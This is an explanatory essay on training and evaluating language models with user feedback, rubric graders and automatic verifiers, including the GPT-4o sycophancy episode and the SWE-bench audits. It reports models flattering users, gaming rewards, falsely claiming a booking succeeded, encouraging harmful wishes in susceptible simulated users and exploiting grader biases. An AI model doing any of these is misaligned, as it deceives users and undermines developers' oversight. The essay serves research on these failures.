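The best-known failure of user feedback is the GPT-4o update that OpenAI released on April 24 and 25, 2025. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately, including new ways to use feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users.

The resulting model was sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. In what it called an early assessment, OpenAI said that the changes together had weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the thumbs signal probably made the problem worse because users sometimes favor agreeable answers. It also saw cases in which the memory feature contributed. OpenAI reported no comparison with a version trained without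 the thumbs signal, so how much that signal contributed is unknown.

Several checks before launch could have caught the problem. The offline evaluations generally looked good, but none of those OpenAI used to decide on releases tracked sycophancy. The A/B test suggested that the small group of users who tried the model liked it. Some expert testers said the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, but they did not name sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. Despite the testers' unease, OpenAI launched the model because of the positive signals from users. It later called this the wrong decision.

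By Sunday, OpenAI had clearly seen the problem by monitoring early use. Late that night, it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation, to reduce the harm. On Monday it began a full rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In its first public statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily.

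In the fuller account that followed, OpenAI promised changes to its release process. It would add tests for sycophancy and treat problems with deception, reliability or personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence was qualitative and A/B results looked good. It also planned to give hands-on testing more weight, let volunteers try some models early, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. I think the promise to let qualitative concerns block a launch is the most important of these, because the A/B test had correctly measured that users liked the model, and a larger test of the same kind would only have confirmed that.

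Later reporting suggests that the pressure to trust such numbers was commercial as well as technical. Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality* relays a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. It reports that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone raised concerns but was overruled when A/B tests showed that users kept coming back. The Star's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), a reprint of the Times report, describes an earlier warning that didn't come from ratings. In March, company leaders received a wave of emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. These users were delighted, so thumbs ratings would presumably have counted their conversations as successes.

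### Meta's training on heart reactions

Meta ran a controlled comparison, which the GPT-4o case lacks. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used the heart, or "Love", reactions that people can attach to answers from the Meta AI chatbot, partly because these reactions were associated with people returning. If a new user's share of hearts was ten percentage points higher on the first day, the odds that they were still active in the second week were 8% higher. This is only a correlation, since people who already like a chatbot may both send hearts and come back.

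Only about 0.1% of messages received a heart. The researchers assembled a million examples, raised the share with hearts to 10%, and trained a reward model to predict whether an answer would get one. Answers without a heart counted as negative examples, although most users had just not reacted. The reward model still predicted well how users would react as a group. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, its average score on a fixed set of prompts correlated at 0.95 with the change in heart reactions in A/B tests.

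They then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. All three had the same rewards for helpfulness and safety, but the weight on predicted hearts was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users.

| Weight on hearts | Change in heart reactions | Average helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | 1.53 | 0.72% |
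| 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 2.8% |

Users often gave hearts at the end of a pleasant conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The model trained with the highest weight on hearts learned to say goodbye when users weren't leaving, sometimes in every turn. Both models trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. Their tone became more cheerful, and hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship. The reward model was poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones, so training on it was very unlikely to make the chatbot more accurate.

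The sparse signal also makes the result for the middle version imprecise. Even with a million prompts per version, the 95% confidence interval for the 9.7% gain runs from under 1% to about 19%. The calculation treats every prompt as independent, although some presumably came from the same person, so the true uncertainty is probably larger. The 28% gain is much more certain.

### Cursor's training on what developers keep

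Cursor, a code editor, has published the clearest cases in which training on user behavior helped. Its Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit and handles more than 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain its training with a simplified reward: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

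0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25

This is positive only when *p* is above 25%, so the model learns to make no suggestion when the chance of acceptance is lower. The training method requires suggestions from the current version of the model, so Cursor releases each new version to users and collects their responses. Each round takes one and a half to two hours.

The new model made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. If both figures refer to the same amount of programming, users accepted only about 1% more suggestions (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). The main benefit was fewer interruptions, which was Cursor's stated aim.

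In March 2026, Cursor described a similar loop for Composer, a model that carries out longer programming tasks. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report that the company can train a new version on user responses every five hours, and that it checks each version for regressions before release. In an A/B test, the model's edits remained in the code 2.28% more often and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, though the post gives no margins of error. Answers also arrived 10.3% faster, which could account for some of the drop in dissatisfaction.

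Composer learned to exploit its reward in two ways. Cursor had been discarding examples with invalid tool commands, so Composer learned to avoid penalties by issuing such commands on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting those examples as failures. Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Cursor changed the reward after monitoring showed that the model's rate of editing code had fallen steeply.

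Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is harder to get away with when the graders are real users trying to get work done, and that each attempt "essentially becomes a bug report". This is true of failures that users can see. A programmer can usually tell at a glance whether a Tab suggestion is the line they meant to type, so acceptance is a good signal for that product. But with Composer, people increasingly judge work they have not read in full. A user who didn't notice a false claim about tests would keep the edit and send no dissatisfied message, so the response would score well on both of Cursor's published measures of user satisfaction.

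### Learning from what users write

Research on training with written complaints has given conflicting results. Liu and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model learns more from the content of a complaint than from the fact that someone complained. They collected conversations in which a classifier had detected negative feedback, and had GPT-4o-mini write new answers, either from the original request alone or from both the request and the complaint. They then fine-tuned two small models on the new answers.

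For one of the models, Vicuna-7B, using the complaints in WildChat raised its score on MT-Bench, a set of 80 short two-part questions, from 6.09 to 6.86. Training on new answers to randomly chosen requests, without complaints, raised it only to 6.19. On WildBench, which contains longer and harder requests from real users, using the complaints lowered the score from 26.0 to 23.4, while training on the random requests raised it to 28.7. One possible reason is that training on complaints teaches a model to guess at unstated wishes, which hurts when the instructions are already clear.

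Some of the noise may come from the classifier rather than the users. When the researchers compared it with their own reading of whole conversations, it found only 36% of the messages that contained feedback, and 39% of those it flagged contained none. Praise was also misleading, because many of the prompts that led to it in logs from Chatbot Arena were attempts to get the model to do something harmful, and the users were encouraging it.

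Peng and colleagues obtained better results from WildChat with stricter filtering. They used a larger classifier, left out messages without clear feedback, and trained a reward model on the remaining 186,000 examples. Its accuracy was comparable to that of reward models trained on human preference pairs, and it improved when the same amount of data came from ten times as many users. They then used the reward model to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on fresh outputs, which raised its average score across six benchmarks from 58.1 to 62.6. With a fixed set of outputs collected in advance, the average rose only to 58.6.

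Some users had complained when the model rightly refused a request, so as part of the filtering, the researchers corrected about 572 such labels, roughly 0.3% of the data. Without this correction, their smaller reward model's accuracy at preferring a proper refusal fell from 90.4% to 28.5%.

### Learning which users to mislead

An average can also hide harm to a small group of users. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users played by language models. In one setting, users asked a therapy chatbot about harmful wishes such as using drugs. Some users were "gameable", meaning that they rewarded encouragement, and their background information described them as gullible or dependent. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned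 to encourage their harmful wishes while answering almost everyone else appropriately. It still did so when the descriptions did not call these users gullible.

A booking assistant gave a false report much like the coding assistant's. When it tried to buy a ticket, the booking tool returned an error that the user could not see. Users tended to react badly to news of an error, so the assistant learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. The researchers then used a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This stopped the lie, but the assistant learned to talk users out of the trip instead. For the therapy chatbot, mixing in safety data did little to reduce harmful behavior, even when that data made up as much as three quarters of the training data. On standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, the version trained with 2% gameable users scored no worse than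 the original model.

Because the users were simulated and the researchers designed their weaknesses, we can't infer from the experiment how often this happens in practice. Sharma and colleagues looked at real conversations for ones that could distort a user's beliefs or lead the user to hand over personal decisions to the model. The most common kind of severe case appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. But in a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for such harm got a thumbs-up more often than average. People who rate conversations may differ from those who don't, and the study did not establish that the harmful content caused the approval. Still, a developer who rewarded thumbs-up ratings would reinforce those conversations more than average ones, and an A/B test of average satisfaction would be unlikely to reveal the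 problem because such conversations are so rare.

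## Building and checking a model that grades

User ratings and A/B tests record what users notice and like. A developer needs a grading model to score every rollout in a training run against a standard the developer chooses. InstructGPT's reward model learned its standard from human rankings. Many developers now write the standard down and prompt a general language model to apply it, a method researchers call LLM-as-a-judge.

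### Origins

In Constitutional AI (2022), Bai and colleagues used written principles at two stages. First, they had a model criticize and rewrite its own responses using a principle, then fine-tuned it on the rewrites. Next, they gave a model two responses to the same prompt, asked which one followed a principle better, and trained a reward model on its answers instead of human comparisons. People still supplied their judgment about harm, but they did so by writing a short set of principles instead of thousands of separate labels.

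A year later, *RLAIF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google, 2023) compared policies trained on AI labels with policies trained on human labels. People rated the two about equally at summarizing text and at helpful dialogue. Both tasks are fairly easy to grade, and the models are now several generations old. The result made AI labels a serious option, but it did not show how accurate a grader would be on expert work.

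### From a standard to a verdict

The developer first has to say what a good output is, precisely enough that two competent people would apply the standard in the same way. "Be honest" is too vague. "Every claim about a command matches the session log" is something a person or a model can check. A rubric divides the standard into criteria of this kind and gives each a weight, and the usual score is

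score = (total weight of the criteria met) / (total weight of all criteria)

According to *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a good rubric draws on expert knowledge, covers common errors as well as merits, weights criteria by importance, and lets a grader check each criterion without outside information.

HealthBench, which Arora, Wei and colleagues at OpenAI released in 2025, has become the template for this approach. It contains 5,000 medical conversations, and physicians wrote criteria for each. It also has 34 consensus criteria that apply across many conversations. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) used these rubrics to grade 3,474 of Google's AI-written search summaries. The grading used 41,180 criteria, with a median of 12 per summary. About 70% of the criteria described content to include, and the rest content to avoid.

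*GAPS* (2025), which presents a rival medical benchmark, objects that HealthBench's physicians gave no clear reason for ranking one point above another, so different items may follow different standards. It instead derives its criteria automatically from clinical guidelines. The complaint about weights is fair, but guidelines contain little about, for example, whether an answer should first ask the patient for a missing detail, so a rubric built only from them would probably miss such things.

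The grader can compare two outputs or judge one at a time. Comparison suits outputs of similar quality, but the number of pairs grows quickly. Sixteen responses to one prompt need 16 single judgments or 120 comparisons. Comparisons show only differences in quality, so a developer who wants to know how often a model fails needs single judgments.

Next, the developer decides what the grader receives besides the output, such as a reference answer or a log of the policy's actions. For the invented coding session, suppose a rubric gives 5 points for a correct repair, 2 for explaining the change, 2 for stating a test result and 3 for making only claims that the log supports. A grader that receives only the closing message would probably give all 12 points to the false report and 10 to the honest one, which says "I have not run the tests". An accurate grader that also receives the log would give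 the false report 9.

### Testing the grader against experts

Before relying on the grader, the developer has experts judge a sample of the same outputs. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) describes a careful version of this check. The researchers drew three items at random for each of 53 diseases, which gave 159 model responses. Three senior physicians who had not helped write the rubrics decided whether each response met each criterion, without knowing one another's verdicts or the grader's.

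Simple agreement is as misleading for graders as for human labelers when one verdict is rare, so medical studies often report macro-F1. For each of the two verdicts, "met" and "not met", it computes

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

Here TP counts the cases where the grader correctly gave that verdict, FP those where it gave the verdict wrongly, and FN those where it should have given it but did not. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the two F1 values. If 90 of 100 sessions are honest, a grader that approves everything agrees with the experts 90% of the time, but its F1 is 0.95 for honest sessions and 0 for dishonest ones, so its macro-F1 is only 0.47. *ClinConsensus* (2026) explains that the plain average makes a rare verdict count as much as a common one.

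Experts also disagree with one another, which limits how high a grader's score can meaningfully go. In *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation of HealthBench, two physicians agreed on 75.6% of items, with a kappa of 0.51. On 52 cases that overlap with the physician-graded English data, physicians agreed with each other at a macro-F1 of 0.728, and the graders came close to that level, agreeing with physicians at 0.667 to 0.674.

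In the evidence-traceable benchmark, a grader qualifies if its macro-F1 is at least the lower quartile of the physicians' own scores, or if the 95% confidence interval for its macro-F1 includes the physicians' mean. The second condition makes a poor grader easier to accept when the sample is small, because a smaller sample gives a wider interval. A developer could avoid this by fixing the sample size in advance and requiring the lower end of the interval to clear a set level.

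Where the grader and the experts differ, the developer should read the cases. Some disagreements will come from a badly worded criterion and others from an expert's mistake. After revising the prompt or the rubric, the developer needs fresh expert labels for the final test, since the revised grader has been fitted to the old ones. The grader's model version, prompt and settings should then stay fixed, so that a change in scores reflects a change in the policy. A fixed grader can give consistent results. HealthBench's GPT-4.1 grader originally scored 0.709 against physicians, and a team that ran the same configuration the next year on a sample of 3,000 responses got 0.707. A developer who updates the grader during training has to repeat the test for each version.

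### Rubrics as a reward

Gunjal and colleagues, at the data company Scale AI, tested whether rubrics could guide training as well as evaluation. They had language models use reference answers to write 7 to 20 criteria for each of about 40,000 medical and scientific questions. They then trained a model with 7 billion parameters by RL, with GPT-4o-mini as the grader. In one version, the grader checked each criterion separately, and a formula added up the weights of the criteria the answer met. In another, the grader read the whole rubric and gave a single rating from 1 to 10, which worked better overall. A generic rubric applied to every question did worse than rubrics written for each question.

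A further experiment trained on 3,500 HealthBench conversations and tested on 1,000 others.

| Reward during training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Rating from 1 to 10, no reference answer | 23.9% |
| Rating from 1 to 10, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric written by a model without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric written by physicians | 34.8% |
| Rubric written by a model with a reference answer | 35.9% |

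Most of the gain from the first row to the last came with the reference answer alone, although a rubric added several more points. The one-point lead of model-written rubrics over physicians' rubrics is too small to mean much. A more serious problem is that GPT-4o-mini graded both the training and the HealthBench evaluation in the main experiments, so a policy that had learned to exploit the grader's weaknesses would have scored well on both. Rubric training also improved accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions, by up to 7% in relative terms. Those questions are scored against an answer key, so some of the improvement was presumably real.

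Criteria can also come from feedback that people have already written. *RLBFF* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) started with about 41,000 prompts, each with two responses and up to three written comments per response. A language model extracted principles such as "clarity" from each comment, recorded whether the response satisfied them, and quoted the supporting words. *RLBFF* discarded principles whose quotations did not match the comment. It also discarded the 13.8% that a response satisfied only partly, because people disagree about what "partly" means. It then kept a principle only if every other annotator of the same response had named a similar one.

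This last filter removed most of the data, leaving about 100,000 of the 1.2 million extracted principles, or 33,000 after merging those that meant the same thing. Three volunteers checked 126 of them, and their majority verdict matched the extraction in 88.9% of cases. Reward models trained on the result did better than conventional ones trained on the same amount of data, and a user can specify which principle they apply. But the filter also removes any concern that only one annotator raised. If only one of three reviewers had opened the log and noticed that the tests never ran, the filter would have removed that comment.

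### Policies that exploit the rubric

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), three of whom had worked on *Rubrics as Rewards*, followed up the doubt about GPT-4o-mini in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained policies with either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as the grader, and regularly regraded the outputs with a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. At each check, they measured the share of criteria newly credited by the training grader since the previous check that all three panel models rejected.

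With GPT-4o-mini as the grader, this share rose during training from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on scientific ones. The training score kept climbing while the panel's score leveled off. With the stronger grader, the share stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. Results on HealthBench, which was not used in training, were consistent with the panel's. The medical policy trained with the weaker grader peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the policy trained with the stronger grader was still improving at the end.

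The researchers sorted 53,447 wrongly credited criteria by cause. In 36%, the criterion had several parts and the response met only some of them. In 35%, the grader credited something the response did not state, and in 29% it accepted a related but different claim. The grading prompt included an instruction to approve a criterion only if the response met all of its parts, but this was not enough to prevent the first kind of error. Splitting multi-part criteria into separate ones should help, although the researchers did not test this.

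A stronger grader did not fix the second problem, which lay in the rubrics. When a panel of three models judged by the rubric, it preferred the answers of the medical policy trained with the strong grader to the original model's on 85.8% of prompts. When the panel judged overall quality without a rubric, it preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, the trained policy gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness and 2.91 for conciseness. About 90% of the rubric weight rewarded answers for including something, so adding material was the easiest way to raise the score. The panel's preference for the original model may partly reflect a taste for shorter answers, but the trained policy also made more incorrect claims.

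*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes a related flaw in weighted sums. A response that misses a critical criterion can make up for the lost reward by satisfying easier ones. The false test report, for example, keeps 9 of its 12 points even when the grader has the log. The developer can group criteria so that a response earns their weight only by meeting all of them, or make honesty a condition for any reward.

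Other remedies act before or during training. *RubricArmor* (2026) proposes finding and repairing defective criteria before RL starts. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) removes a random part of the rubric at each step, so the policy never trains on the same checklist twice. This makes it harder to exploit any one criterion, but it can't add a penalty that the rubric lacks. The paper also recommends running a second, stronger grader from another model family every 20 training steps on unfamiliar prompts. The warning signs are a growing gap between the two graders' scores and a growing share of criteria that only the training grader accepts.

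Mahmoud and colleagues found a way to detect, without a second grader, when answer quality stops improving. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt, sampled answers, and measured how much less likely the policy was to produce those answers without the rubric. The difference shrank as the policy improved and stopped shrinking when quality stopped improving. In all four main runs, it was smallest within 100 training steps of the best panel score.

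### Biases in graders

Graders can favor answers that appear first, are longer, sound confident, or come from the grader's own model family. Much of the evidence for these biases dates from 2023 and 2024, so a developer should measure them again in the model that will do the grading.

Mahmoud and colleagues measured a more basic bias in recent graders, leniency. Judged against the panel's majority on medical answers, Qwen3-30B-A3B wrongly approved 37.1% of all criteria and wrongly rejected 1.0%. GPT-4o-mini wrongly approved 10.3% and wrongly rejected 6.8%. GPT-5 was nearly balanced, at 4.4% and 3.0%. In RL, false approvals are more dangerous than false rejections because the policy repeats whatever earns approval.

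Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested how quickly a policy learns to exploit a bias in its grader. They took a normal grader and added a bonus of 0.5 whenever an output contained a chosen feature: certain words, a fixed format, a blessing, or praise of its own quality. Because they had added the bias themselves, they could track the score with and without it. A 4-billion-parameter policy learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight runs, starting anywhere from step 68 to step 478. It did so sooner when good answers already tended to contain the feature, because training on the real task then made the feature more common.

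Of the four planted biases, self-praise is the closest to a confident tone, and it did the most damage. After training on medical questions with this bias, the policy scored 36.1 on HealthBench, compared with 47.4 without the bias and 42.8 before any training. When the researchers trained on instruction following, self-praise cut the score on an instruction benchmark from 33.3 to 23.7 but slightly raised the score on Arena-Hard, where a model compares answers. They suspect that the Arena-Hard grader favored the same habits. A bonus of half a point is probably larger than most natural biases, so biases in ordinary graders may not be discovered as quickly.

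| Bias | How to measure it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Order | Grade each pair in both orders | Keep verdicts that survive the swap and count the rest as ties |
| Length | Add true but useless text and grade again | Add criteria that penalize irrelevant and false content |
| Self-preference | Regrade with a model from another developer | Use a grader or panel from other developers |
| Confident tone | Insert "I have verified this" and grade again | Require the grader to cite evidence from the log or reference |
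| Leniency | Compare false approvals with false rejections | Use a stronger grader and split criteria that have several parts |

Some recent work uses these remedies. Wang, Zeng and colleagues counted a comparison as correct only if the grader chose the right answer in both orders. When a grader and a graded model come from the same company, *JHealthBench-L* also reports the model's rank under a second grader.

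### What grading costs

A grading call that reads 4,000 tokens and writes 500 costs 1.2 cents, assuming prices of $2 per million tokens read and $8 per million written. One pass over 20,000 prompts with 16 responses each, as in *Rubrics as Rewards*, would cost about $3,800. An expert paid $86 an hour who spent three minutes on each response would cost $4.30 per response. The same pass would take 16,000 hours and cost nearly $1.4 million. Only very quick human labels, such as the students' right-or-wrong marks at two cents each, come close to the model's price.

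Grading each of a dozen criteria in a separate call, as in *Does the Citation Matter?*, costs several times as much as grading the whole rubric in one call. Mahmoud and colleagues note that GPT-OSS-120B was much more expensive to run than GPT-4o-mini, and that this is partly why weak graders remain common. The developer also has to pay experts to check the grader.

### Correcting a failure rate for the grader's errors

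A grader can also estimate how often a model fails, but the share of outputs it flags is usually wrong, because it misses some failures and flags some good outputs. Two numbers describe these errors. Sensitivity is the share of real failures that the grader flags. Specificity is the share of acceptable outputs that it leaves unflagged. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

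true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a grader with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95% flags 12% of coding sessions for false claims about tests. The estimated true rate is (0.12 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.07 / 0.75, or 9.3%. At that rate, about 933 of every 10,000 sessions contain a false claim. The grader flags 747 of these and 453 of the other 9,067, so more than a third of its 1,200 flags are false alarms.

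The developer has to estimate sensitivity and specificity from outputs that experts have labeled, called the calibration set, and this adds uncertainty. Let *p* be the flagged share of *n* graded sessions, *θ* the corrected failure rate, *se* the sensitivity and *sp* the specificity, with *m₁* failures and *m₀* acceptable sessions in the calibration set. In a simplified form of the interval that Lee, Zeng and colleagues use, the 95% margin is

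1.96 × √[*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + (1 − *θ*)² *sp*(1 − *sp*)/*m₀* + *θ*² *se*(1 − *se*)/*m₁*] / (*se* + *sp* − 1)

With 10,000 graded sessions and exactly known error rates, the margin would be 0.8 percentage points. If those rates are estimated from 100 failures and 100 acceptable sessions, the margin is 5.3 points, giving an interval of 4.0% to 14.7%. Grading more sessions barely helps because the uncertainty in the error rates stays the same, as *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) also points out. Nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the specificity, so the developer should label more acceptable sessions. A rule derived by Lee, Zeng and colleagues would split the same 200 labels into about 157 acceptable sessions and 43 failures, reducing the margin to 4.5 points.

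A developer could instead estimate the failure rate from the expert labels alone. With 500 randomly chosen sessions, the margin is 2.5 points. If the developer uses those labels to calibrate this grader, the margin is 2.8 points even with unlimited graded sessions, so the grader makes the estimate slightly worse. Lee, Zeng and colleagues found the same for all seven graders they tested on Chatbot Arena comparisons, though GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough to help on an easier benchmark.

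Another method, PPI++, gets a more precise estimate from the same labels. It starts with the failure rate experts found in the labeled sample and adjusts it based on the difference between the grader's flag rate in that sample and its flag rate overall. The adjustment is small if the grader is poor. In the invented example, PPI++ would cut the margin to about 1.9 points.

The older formula has one practical advantage. If the grader's sensitivity and specificity stay the same, the developer can reuse those estimates next month without buying new labels, even if the failure rate has changed. PPI++ generally needs new labels for each model's outputs.

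The correction fails when the calibration set doesn't represent the outputs under test. If the set contains mostly blatant failures, the developer will overestimate the sensitivity. The formula also assumes the expert labels are correct, which is doubtful where physicians disagree on a quarter of the items. When sensitivity and specificity sum to barely more than 100%, the denominator is close to zero, and small errors in either produce large errors in the result. The estimate can also be negative, as it would be if the grader in the example flagged fewer than 5% of sessions.

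The most common danger is a change in the graded model. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared two models on biology questions with known answers. Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but a grader's raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting the verdicts with one set of error rates for both models put Gemma 33 points behind, with a confidence interval from 19 to 49. The grader was much worse at judging Gemma's answers than Qwen's. The PPI++ method, which used separate labels for each model, correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points.

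Fiedler recommends comparing the grader's sensitivity plus specificity on the two models before using one correction for both, but a shared correction can mislead even when the difference is small. On mathematics questions, the two models were almost equally accurate, and the grader's sensitivity plus specificity did not differ between them by a statistically clear amount. The shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero.

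Training against the grader makes such a change likely, because RL reinforces failures that the grader misses. Suppose the coding assistant's next version makes false claims just as often, in 9.3% of sessions, but words them so that the grader catches only half. The share of sessions flagged falls from 12% to 9.2%. If the developer still uses the old sensitivity of 80%, the formula estimates the rate of false claims at 5.6%, and the developer would wrongly report that they had fallen by 40%. Before comparing versions, the developer should have experts label a random sample of the new version's sessions, including ones the grader did not flag, and use those labels to re-estimate both of the grader's error rates.

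## Using tests and other automatic checkers

When a program can decide whether an output is correct, a developer can use that program, called a verifier, instead of a grading model. A verifier is usually inexpensive to run, and its result doesn't depend on how confident the output sounds. But it checks only what its author thought to check, and it can accept wrong outputs or reject correct ones.

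### How verifiers work

For math problems with a single correct answer, an answer matcher finds the final answer in the response, converts it to a standard form and compares it with a reference answer. It may compare text, allow a small numerical difference or use algebra to test whether two expressions are equal. A simple matcher will reject "180 minutes" when the reference says "3 hours", an example from Wang and colleagues' paper on RLBFF.

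The policy writes proofs in a formal language such as Lean, and a program checks every step. This guarantees that the proof establishes the formal statement, but that statement may be a wrong translation of the original problem. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, describes an audit that reported 4,833 defects in five collections of Lean problems. Some statements were trivially true, which inflates scores, and others were impossible to prove, which lowers them.

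For code, the verifier runs the program against unit tests. SWE-bench, a benchmark built from real bug reports in 12 open-source Python projects, checks each repair with tests that failed on the original code and regression tests that already passed. The model receives the bug report and the code but not the tests, and its repair must pass all of them.

For an agent task, the verifier can inspect the final state of the files or database the agent worked on. If a shop asks an agent to refund an order, a script can check that the refund exists and has the right amount. It should also check that nothing else changed, since an agent that refunded every order would otherwise pass.

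### What verifiers cannot see

A verifier that checks only the result does not check how the policy reached it. On multiple-choice questions, a policy with flawed reasoning may still pick the right option, and *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR* (2026) warns that the reward then encourages the flawed reasoning. With four options, a random guess is right a quarter of the time. Coding tests have the same limitation. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, dropped the SWE-bench Pro benchmark because some models had copied solutions from the projects' commit histories.

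Hidden tests also can't catch the coding assistant's false claim that "all 42 tests pass". A second program could search the session log for a test command and compare its output with the claim, but the developer has to think of that check first.

### What verifiers cost

Matching an answer takes almost no compute, while unit tests need an isolated copy of the project for each rollout. Using a language model as a second check adds training time. Gupta and Joshi describe a method that ran a small model only when the answer matcher rejected a response, which lengthened each training step by 6%. Another combination of rules and a model added 25.7% to training time.

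Good tests are expensive to build. To create SWE-bench Verified, a cleaned-up version of SWE-bench, OpenAI had three software engineers review each of 1,699 problems and kept 500, but many faulty tests remained. If each of the 5,097 reviews took an hour and paid $86, the average hourly rate Mercor claims for its experts, the work would have cost about $440,000, or nearly $900 per problem kept.

### Why rare success makes false positives dangerous

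The false-positive rate is the share of wrong outputs that the verifier accepts (false positives), and the false-negative rate is the share of correct outputs that it rejects (false negatives).

Suppose a policy makes 10,000 attempts at hard problems and 2% are right. The verifier accepts all the right attempts and 3% of the wrong ones.

| Attempts | Number | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 200 | 200 |
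| Wrong | 9,800 | 294 |

The verifier gives the correct verdict on 97% of attempts, but about 60% of the attempts it rewards (294 of 494) are wrong. If the problems were easier and half of the attempts were right, it would reward 5,000 right attempts and 150 wrong ones, so only 3% of the rewarded attempts would be wrong. A developer who tests a verifier on easy problems can therefore badly underestimate the harm it will do on hard ones.

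RL often compares a group of attempts at the same problem and reinforces the better ones. At the rates in the table, about a third of groups of eight independent attempts contain at least one accepted attempt. In 55% of those groups, every accepted attempt is wrong.

The effect on training depends on which wrong attempts the verifier accepts. If it accepts them at random, any given wrong approach is rewarded only 3% of the time, while a right one always is, so training still favors right answers on average. But all 294 wrong attempts it accepts might use the same trick, such as returning the exact values the tests check for. That trick would succeed every time and would start out more common than the real solution.

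### How often real verifiers are wrong

The figures below come from studies that Gupta and Joshi reviewed. Because the figures measure different things, they are better for showing typical kinds of error than for ranking the verifiers.

| Verifier | Correct outputs rejected | Wrong outputs accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Answer matchers, mathematics | 7% to 14% | At most 1% of accepted answers were wrong |
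| Answer matchers, general science | 42% to 65% | No figure |
| Language model checking answers on MATH-500, a set of competition problems | 16.2% | 33.6% |
| Unit tests for MBPP, a set of short Python tasks | No figure | 15.3% of programs that fuller tests rejected |
| Unit tests in SWE-bench Verified | See the audit below | An attacker found a wrong repair that passed on 28.5% of sampled tasks |
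| Scripts grading agents | No figure | 13 models exploited them at rates from 0% to 22.3% |

More thorough tests can also be wrong. When researchers inspected the MBPP programs that passed the original tests but failed the more thorough ones, only about half were incorrect.

Answer matchers mostly err by rejecting correct answers written in a form their developers didn't expect. Their settings greatly affect how often this happens. On the same set of answers, all equivalent to the reference, four configurations of common mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2%. One of them also accepted answers that were off by one whenever the reference was 10,000 or larger, an error that a policy could learn to exploit.

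Unit tests often accept wrong programs because they check only the cases their author included. Tests taken from an earlier bug fix can also reject correct programs, as two OpenAI audits found.

### The SWE-bench audits

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in the tests or description of 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the problems, the tests required details that a correct repair didn't need. For example, one set of tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentioned, so a working repair that used another name failed. In 18.8%, the tests checked for behavior that wasn't in the description. For example, one description covered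 a single bug, but its tests came from a repair that fixed three.

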